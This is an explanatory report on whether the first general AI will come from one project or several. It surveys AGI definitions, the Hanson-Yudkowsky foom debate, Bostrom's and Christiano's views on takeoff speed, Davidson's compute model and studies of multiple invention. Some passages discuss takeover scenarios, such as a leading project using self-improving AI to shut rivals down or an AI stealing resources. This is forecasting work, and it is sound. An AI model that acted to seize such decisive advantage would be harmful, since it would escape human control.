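# Whether the First General AI Comes from One Project or Several, and Whether Anyone Could Tell

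## What would count as the first general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of cognitive task. Several companies aim to build it. Forecasters disagree about whether one company will build it well before the others or several will do so at nearly the same time, and about whether anyone could tell which system came first. The answers matter for who controls the technology and how much time everyone else has to respond. They also depend on what "general AI" means, and the people building it disagree about that.

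### Narrow and general AI

The term "general AI" began as a contrast with narrow AI, which performs well only in a limited set of tasks. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives as examples programs that recognise postcodes, detect credit card fraud or filter spam. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov at chess but could not have beaten him at anything else, except perhaps multiplication.

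Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Legg was suggesting a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, and the term became associated with a small community of researchers who thought the field's goals had become too modest.

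"General" describes the breadth of a system's abilities, though people often use it to mean "very good". George Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* treats breadth and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman, while the first large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. A definition of general AI must therefore specify both how broad and how skilled a system has to be. The usual choice for skill is the human level, which Goertzel told Musser "is an arbitrary point". In this report, "the crossing" means the change from narrow to general ability, whether or not it has an exact date.

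### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI for AI that is highly autonomous and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". A system that needs a person to steer it does not qualify, nor does one that only matches human workers. But OpenAI does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, a system that could do every office job might still fall short.

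Other people have tried to make the economic test more precise. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly equated AGI with systems able to earn $100 billion in profits, according to *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news, a newsletter by the writer Jasmine Sun. Profit is easy to measure, but it doesn't establish general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses work instead of profit in its overview *AGI*, which defines the term as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months.

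In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, rating systems separately on performance and generality. Performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the table are theirs, and the right-hand column shows how they rated the chatbots of 2023.

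| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
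| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to specify how many that is, but they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent and still fail at plenty of tasks. They think "Competent AGI" fits most older definitions best, and they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional". So "AGI" can mean the level of the median skilled adult or that of the top one percent, depending on who is using the term.

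Morris and colleagues also judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. A model that its developer never released could therefore qualify as the first general AI, although it could not under a definition based on jobs already replaced.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scoring scheme. It defines an AGI as a system that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system that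 scores 100% is an AGI.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's results were uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system scoring 90% overall would be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia if the missing tenth were memory storage. In August 2026 their website still gave scores for only those two models, and none for the systems now at the frontier.

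The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is imprecise in places. They admit that its equal weights are a choice. A score of 100% requires mastery of every tested dimension, and many people with university degrees would presumably fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, praises the clear human yardstick but finds it unclear whether a system could qualify by answering prompts, without acting on its own. OpenAI requires autonomy, so a system that only answers prompts would not meet its definition.

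Researchers also disagree about whether to count a system's tools. Burnell and colleagues, whose 2026 framework is Google DeepMind's follow-up to the Levels, want to test a whole system with its built-in tools, including the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search tool that makes up for unreliable recall as a "contortion" that hides a weakness. The same model with the same search engine could therefore look general to one group and deficient to the other. Burnell and colleagues also changed the Levels' comparison group from adults skilled at each task to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They chart a system against that sample on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, but don't name a score that would make it an AGI.

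The fourth kind of definition leaves out most of this and is based on whether AI can do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Recursive AI for a system that can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development, and produce markedly more advanced systems, without human input. They distinguish it from AGI and think it could come earlier or later. A system that excels at research might be very bad at music or at reading faces. Toner suggests fully automated AI research as one of several milestones that people could name instead of AGI, a term she thinks is no longer useful.

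Automating AI research is an appealing milestone because its date would matter. It would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. The companies are openly pursuing it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI also expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that he now believes AI research will be automated from end to end.

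The meaning of "fully automated" also varies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Toner and colleagues also include designing and manufacturing better hardware. If a company's models handled all four stages but human engineers still designed its chips, the company would have automated everything on Chan's list but only part of Toner's.

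Toner argues that AI progress has been so uneven that systems are likely to meet the different definitions at widely separated dates. If AI had improved evenly, Toner notes, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, a system would meet all the definitions at roughly the same time, and the choice between them wouldn't matter much. With uneven progress, more than one system may rightly be called the first. Sun describes Anthropic as trying to win by automating AI research before anything else. If it succeeded, but a competitor was first to fix memory, vision and speech, Anthropic would have the first Recursive AI and the competitor would have the first AGI on the ten-ability scale. Whether any of these definitions marks an exact threshold is a further question.

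I think the research definition matters most for the contest between projects, because it concerns the one ability that could directly widen a project's lead. The ten-ability scale is more useful for settling who was first, because outsiders with access to a model can run the tests themselves.

### How many, how far apart, and who dominates

People who ask whether general AI will come from one project or several often conflate three questions: how many projects will ever reach general AI, how much time will pass between one arrival and the next, and whether one project will end up with decisive power over the others.

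In this report, a project is an organisation, or a group sharing its work, that trains AI systems under one direction. A company that only rents or downloads somebody else's model does not count as a project. A project's lead is how far ahead of the next project it is, measured in time. The frontier is the highest capability any system has reached, and the public frontier counts only released systems. The two can differ because developers often use new models internally before releasing them.

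In a hypothetical case, Project A reaches general AI in January, B follows in July, and C and D get there by December. The count is four, and A's lead is six months. Over the next two years, A's engineers take jobs elsewhere, its methods leak, and all four projects end up with systems of similar strength, so none dominates. Someone who predicted that one project would get there first was right, and so was someone who predicted that several would get there, but neither prediction was enough to tell which project, if any, would dominate.

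In a second version of the story, the dates are the same, but A's system is so good at AI research that by July it has produced successors far beyond anything B can build, and A uses them to shut B down. B still arrives six months after A, but A now dominates. The two stories differ in the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A six-month lead is a small head start if takeoff lasts ten years, but if takeoff lasts three months, A completes it before B begins.

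An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several actors of comparable power remain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A project can build the first general AI without having this advantage. It may lack the computing power to run many copies of its system, its government may step in, or it may not recognize that the system is general AI.

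### Who could be first

In 2017, Seth Baum made the first attempt to list every candidate, for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 45 active projects in 30 countries. The largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic project based in Lausanne. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, counted 72 projects in 37 countries.

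Almost all of the apparent growth came from better searching. Using the new methods, the researchers found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the true increase was about two. They relied on published information and treat their totals as lower bounds. The projects varied widely, from Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, to DeepMind, and the largest had over a hundred times the staff of the smallest.

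The surveys were a rather poor guide to who would be leading in 2026. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because there were far too many such groups to study one by one, but deep learning produced today's leading systems. They also could not have listed Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek, which did not exist yet. Of the large projects on both lists, only DeepMind and OpenAI still look like serious candidates.

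In late 2026, the developers at the public frontier are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google DeepMind (Gemini). *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives each its own route to general AI and adds a fourth for Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", but disliking the term "general AI" does not rule a company out as a candidate.

The developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are behind them. The main ones are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). METR lists DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build AGI. Meta was for some years the best-known Western developer of open-weight models, with Llama.

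The number of candidate projects could also fall by agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI kept that promise, two candidates would become one shortly before AGI was reached. But OpenAI would itself have to judge that a rival was both close and careful enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements, so I would not rely much on the promise.

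## Why do some expect one project to get there first and others several?

Forecasters disagree about whether one project will reach general AI well before the rest or several will arrive close together, mostly because they disagree about how AI improves. If a system can do most of the work of improving itself, a small head start could grow very large before anyone catches up. But if improvements come from thousands of people who copy, buy and build on one another's work, the leader will struggle to get far ahead.

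The economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list in 1998 that AI progress would come from many contributors. If most of it came from half a dozen big insights, he wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly untrue and concluded that progress depends on many little insights that take years to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity* by citing new biological research that challenged the idea of evolution as a long series of tiny mutations.

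They resumed the argument in 2008, when Yudkowsky was working on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in the ability of a single AI system.

### One system improving itself

Yudkowsky's argument for a single winner goes roughly like this:

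1. Intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, meaning how a mind is organised, and good architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights.
2. An AI that understands its own design can improve the very part of itself that makes the improvements.
3. Beyond some threshold, each improvement makes further ones easier to find, and nothing about the human level stops this.
4. Rivals can't easily use the leader's improvements, because their systems work differently and the leader has little reason to share.
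5. The first project past the threshold therefore ends up far ahead of the others.

Self-improvement is unusual. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not change how evolution works. People have used science to get better at science, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compares this kind of progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed *v*, who covers a distance *x* = *vt* in time *t*. If the speed instead rises in proportion to the distance already covered, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thinks AI research will progress this way once AI is doing it.

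Hanson replied that economies are already full of such loops. Dozens of factors speed one another up, but other things hold them back, so the result is usually steady exponential growth. Anyone who picks two factors that reinforce each other and leaves out diminishing returns can make a model that accelerates to infinity.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the problem as one of returns on investment. An AI puts effort into improving AI, and the improvement gives it more ability to put into the next round. He illustrated this with a nuclear reactor, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. After *n* rounds, one neutron has become *k*ⁿ, so the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly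 because it depended on a small share of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same *k* on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI, Yudkowsky describes three cases:

| Return on effort | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power | Self-improvement fizzles out |
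| *k* slightly above 1 | AI joins an economy in which no single system contributes more than a tiny share | Growth speeds up across the world |
| *k* far above 1, with quick returns | An AI can rewrite its software or get more computers without waiting for new chip factories | One system pulls far ahead |

He attributes the middle case, roughly, to Hanson. His evidence for the last case is that evolving from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as evolving from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also evidence about natural selection, and the improvements that are hard to evolve may not be the ones that are hard to engineer.

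In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky also argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that an AI could pass the human level just by correcting them. He said that scientists spend most of their effort on false leads, and estimated that avoiding these would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson was unpersuaded, saying he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

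They also disagreed about how much growth the theory required. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, growth he put at twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky said he had in mind some years of work to reach the threshold, followed by perhaps two to six orders of magnitude before the AI mastered molecular nanotechnology. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition in which Yudkowsky had written of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", but during the debate he said that a foom lasting two years would still support his conclusion. A competitor six months behind would have time to copy the leader during a two-year foom, so the case for a single winner would then rely much more on competitors being unable to copy the leader's improvements.

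### Many small contributions

Hanson's argument starts from a different idea of intelligence:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do many kinds of mental task, and each kind needs its own well-tuned methods and knowledge.
2. Such methods and knowledge mostly accumulate through small improvements by a large community.
3. Innovators usually gain by selling their improvements, and others learn from them.
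4. So no single project can improve its AI much faster than everyone else together.

Hanson expects advanced AI to take thousands of inventions in thousands of places, as industry did. He asks the reader to picture somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming, and that it involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop and carrying it into the town square. Even an insect's abilities seem messy to Hanson. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he doubts that researchers could yet solve all the small problems that insects solve, even with enough hardware.

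Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. This is close to self-improvement, and Engelbart had a very good idea of what the tools would look like. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed, without having become unusually productive even at making tools. Hanson thinks that seeing a demonstration of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from the people who build and use them. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better tools did not improve his engineers' brains.

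The two also disagreed about whether AI projects could copy from each other. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems would be too different to exchange what they had learned. Two systems might each have a concept of an apple, but each would store it in a form the other couldn't read. A new project would therefore find it easier to learn from the original data than to import another system's knowledge. Hanson replied that new technologies often begin with a confusing variety of designs and then settle on a standard one, which lets competitors share parts and methods. He argued that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that build on each other's work.

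Yudkowsky later moved some way towards Hanson's view, though he still expected one system to pull ahead. He wrote in 2013 that outcomes with many projects had come to seem more plausible to him, both because of Hanson's argument and because sharing algorithms had made open-source chess programs improve faster.

He also offered an explanation for why some leads persist and others vanish. A country that is behind can import what others have already worked out, so China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year while Australia's grew at 3%. Without such borrowing, the most advanced country should keep extending its lead, if knowledge produces more knowledge. Early humans did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees could not acquire human genes. The question for AI projects is whether those that are behind can acquire the leader's advances, as countries can.

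High enough returns would make even that irrelevant. In an example that Yudkowsky considers too extreme to be plausible, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds. A competitor is very unlikely to find the trick in those five seconds, and the discoverer has no reason to sell it in the meantime.

Hanson also allows for big winners. He listed conditions that widen the best competitor's lead, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks and shared standards narrow it. In his view, farming and industry produced less lopsided results than some earlier transitions because information had become easier to copy.

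### A takeoff shorter than the gap

Bostrom's argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* depends more on timing than on how minds work. If takeoff is shorter than the leading project's lead, that project can finish before any rival begins. Competing projects in past technology races have typically been months or years apart, so this would probably happen if takeoff took only days or weeks.

According to AI Impacts' summary of Bostrom, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff would almost certainly involve one project, a slow one would probably involve several, and a moderate one could go either way. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, so he expects a single project to go through takeoff alone unless projects collaborate extensively beforehand.

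Bostrom expects rapid progress because, in his model, a system's intelligence increases at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, which he calls the crossover, each improvement raises the effort available for the next. Progress then accelerates unless the work gets harder at least as quickly.

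Katja Grace (2014) objected in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter, that most of the leading system's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving similarly fast. Hanson objected that the leader has to out-innovate everyone else combined, although everyone else can use much the same feedback between better software and better research. A project that cuts itself off to protect its secrets also gives up the income from selling its work.

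A bigger version of this problem is that any one project is small compared with the rest of the world. One estimate in the 2014 discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even that increase would give the team only a modest fraction of total output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant answered that a project would not need to out-produce the whole world, because it could steal resources or dominate one crucial area.

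Even so, Christiano accepted the central step in Bostrom's argument, that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took others by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. So his disagreement with Bostrom was about whether such changes are likely.

### The slightly worse version

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano explained why he doubted that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. For most things people try to do, a slightly worse version is easier to achieve. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly less powerful system would be worth nearly as much to them, so somebody will build the weaker system first. By the time an AI can transform the world, its predecessors will already have changed it a great deal.

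If general AI arrives after a series of weaker systems, one company could still build them all, but several projects become more likely because the weaker systems are valuable. They attract money and competitors, which leaves few large, cheap improvements for one project to find alone.

Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff based on world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve very fast growth. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year across the whole world, which is faster than China grew at its peak.

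History mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such doubling in about five thousand years.

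Yudkowsky's usual counterexample is the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, but only humans have built reactors and gone to the Moon, which suggests that a small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could leave an easy improvement in that ability unused for a long time. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so he expects them to find easy improvements early.

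*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using world output as a proxy for takeoff speed. Output reflects how people use AI, and a company could have a very capable system for months before the economy showed much sign of it.

The test can also classify a takeoff as fast even when AI grows smoothly. A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can do any human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year, the total is 2 units when AI output equals human output and 4 a year later, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before the total reached 2, AI contributed only 1/81 of a unit, so the total was just over 1. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the total doubled over those four years too, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples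 every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total rose only from about 1 to 1.5 over the preceding four years, so that takeoff counts as fast.

### Jumps in past technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to find out how often technology jumps. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs, and measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology had been gaining two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now reaches 800. It has made a hundred years' progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

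The researchers ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it. They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large, and 14 of those were also robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which affected 12 of the 38 trends. Grace (2020), summarising the work when it covered 37 trends, added five events that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

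Nuclear weapons jumped about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. But they did not clearly improve the energy released per dollar, so the same invention can be a jump by one measure and not by another. The best chess programs never jumped ten years or more ahead of the trend between 1984 and 2018.

These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain them. AI Impacts treats its figures as a rough upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate study of 50 technologies, estimates that about four would show a large, robust jump, and suggests that even this may be too high.

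The study is good evidence against assuming a jump by default, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. He expects AI to be different because AI could do the research that improves it, which none of the technologies in the study did. A jump also wouldn't guarantee a single winner, since the method behind it might spread quickly.

### Continuous and still fast

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed in 2023 that AI could improve without any jump and still change the world in a few years. His model covers the period from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. A task counts if AI could do it, even if no one uses AI for it yet.

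The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times more of it. With spending rising, chips and algorithms improving, and AI doing a growing share of the research, he expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one.

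A rough calculation shows why he expected AI research to speed up so much. He supposed that about 20,000 good researchers were then doubling the quality of AI software every two years, so each doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that by the time general AI arrived, the easy discoveries would be gone and a doubling would take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A tenth of the computers used to train the first general AI could run about 100 million copies of it, enough to do 4 million years of work in under a month.

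In practice the copies would get in one another's way and would have to wait for experiments and new chips. Davidson's model includes these limits. He estimated that if general AI arrived by 2100, there was a 10% chance that takeoff would take less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten years. In a separate estimate, he expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people chose to slow down.

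Some of his inputs were soon out of date. He assumed investors would recognize AI's potential in about 2034, but the surge in spending came years earlier. It is still true that the faster progress is, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead creates. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold in three years, it grows more than fourfold every six months. A competitor six months behind would then be training its systems with less than a quarter of the leader's effective compute, even without a sudden jump. Whether that is enough to make one project dominant depends on what the extra capability is worth and how quickly the competitor can copy it.

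### The premise on which they divide

The two camps disagree about whether one project's AI can improve itself faster than the rest of the world can improve and copy. Yudkowsky and Bostrom think it probably can, once AI does most of the research. Christiano expects competitors to have nearly equal systems by then, and Hanson thinks the rest of the world contributes too much to progress for one project to outpace it. If one project can outpace everyone else, even a lead of a few months could be decisive; otherwise, the first to reach general AI may be only slightly ahead of the others.

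Since 2023, events have mostly matched Hanson's views on sharing and content. The leading companies train similar kinds of neural network, sell access to them, and draw on an enormous stock of human writing. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of what people already know. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him describing recent machine learning systems as "relatively close to each other in their abilities", and several companies are still at the frontier. None of them looks like the small team in the scenario he was criticising, which starts with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

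Hanson was wrong about the method, though. In 2008 he called the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence "pure fantasy", and as late as 2014 he thought software might take centuries to rival people. Large language models have come much of the way to human-level intelligence by learning from data with a fairly general method. That fits Yudkowsky's belief in general learning better than Hanson's picture of thousands of separately built parts. But Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks and expected a well-designed AI to need little data. He later acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much earlier and faster than his view in the debate implied.

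Christiano's expectation about weaker versions has held up well. Systems that fall short of general AI by most definitions are already better than most people at some tasks, and they speed up programming and mathematics. His economic test is unresolved, because world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one. If AI became capable of nearly everything before companies had reorganised around the weaker versions, a one-year doubling could still come before a four-year one.

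The progress so far is weaker evidence about self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected little from self-improvement below the threshold, so years of steady progress by several companies don't count heavily against him. People did most of the AI research in those years, and the companies now want their models to do it.

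## What does the history of invention suggest?

As long as people do most of the research, general AI will be a human invention, and people have often invented the same thing more than once. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Such cases suggest that more than one project will reach general AI, but they are less useful for predicting how much time will separate the projects.

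### Inventions with several inventors

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Most of the repeats came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Robert Merton (1963) called these "multiples" and attributed them to scientists who had never met building on the same knowledge and responding to the same social and intellectual pressures. He also noted that people had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery for at least a century and a half.

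In 1961 Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones that need special explanation are "singletons", which only one person ever made (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Henry Cavendish's work gives this some support, because many of his discoveries were still unknown when he died and other scientists made them again. Usually, though, a discovery becomes public and everyone else stops looking for it. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes Merton's singletons as "merely forestalled multiples". That view makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can always say that somebody else would have made the discovery.

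A more basic objection is that many of the listed cases were not the same invention. Charles Parsons usually gets the credit for inventing the steam turbine in 1884, but Gustaf de Laval had invented a different type in 1882. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, but Kilby's prototype had fine wires connecting its parts, while Noyce's design put the connections on the chip itself. Each pair counts as a multiple only if the invention is described broadly enough to cover both designs. "General AI" is a very broad description, so a historian could easily list two systems as a multiple even if one was good at research and the other at everything else.

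Some repeated inventions weren't independent either. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear made it.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) tries to allow for both problems. Potter took about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each one, leaving out efforts that seemed purely derivative. He counted an earlier description only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor qualified, although a working one almost certainly could not have been made with the materials of the time. Potter found other efforts for 105 of the inventions (55%), and in 72 cases (38%) more than one effort succeeded or came close.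 The rate of multiple efforts varied little over the period or between types of invention.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley makes the stronger claim that almost all significant new technologies are invented by independent teams at nearly the same time. Potter's figures don't support "almost all", at least if a second team counts only when it had something that nearly worked.

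The rate is far lower for ordinary ideas. Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous cases show only that multiple discovery is possible, so he looked for studies that counted repeats across a whole field. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implied that about 2.5% of research projects were overtaken by someone else's work, and a later study of structural biology found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance that someone else will publish an idea is 2–3% each year, the chance that nobody will publish it in the next 20 years is better than even. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody will publish it falls to 12%.

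Clancy thinks important ideas are closer to the 10% figure, because more people work on them. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. People have long known that general AI would be important, and many are now trying to build it, so it probably has more than one potential inventor. But it could depend on a method whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and Clancy expects few people to be working on ideas like that.

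### What chance would produce

Chance alone would produce many multiple discoveries, so they don't by themselves show that progress is inevitable. If a thousand scientists each made one of a thousand possible discoveries at random, some discoveries would have several discoverers and others would have none.

The Poisson distribution describes this. If the average number of independent makers per discovery is *m*, the probability that a discovery has exactly *k* makers is *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ/*k*!. In the example *m* is 1, so about 368 discoveries would have no maker, 368 would have one, 184 two, and 80 three or more.

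Historians see only the discoveries that somebody made. The share of those with at least two makers is

1 − *m*·*e*⁻ᵐ / (1 − *e*⁻ᵐ).

The second term is the probability of exactly one maker divided by the probability of at least one. For *m* = 1, a table in Memorial University's *The Poisson Distribution* gives a 63.2% probability of at least one maker and a 26.4% probability of at least two, so 42% of the discoveries made are multiples. For *m* = 3, the share is 84%. A modest increase in the number of people working on a problem can therefore change multiple discovery from common to normal.

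The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested this model, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested it. *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of Simonton's own papers, reports that in 1978 he found the model could account for almost all the variation in how often discoveries on Merton's list, and on Ogburn and Thomas's, had two makers, three makers and so on. He concluded that many discoveries had probably failed to happen. Researchers can estimate such failures from the discoveries that did happen. Under the model, discoveries with three makers should be *m*/3 times as common as those with two, so counting both gives an estimate of *m*, which determines the proportion of discoveries with no maker.

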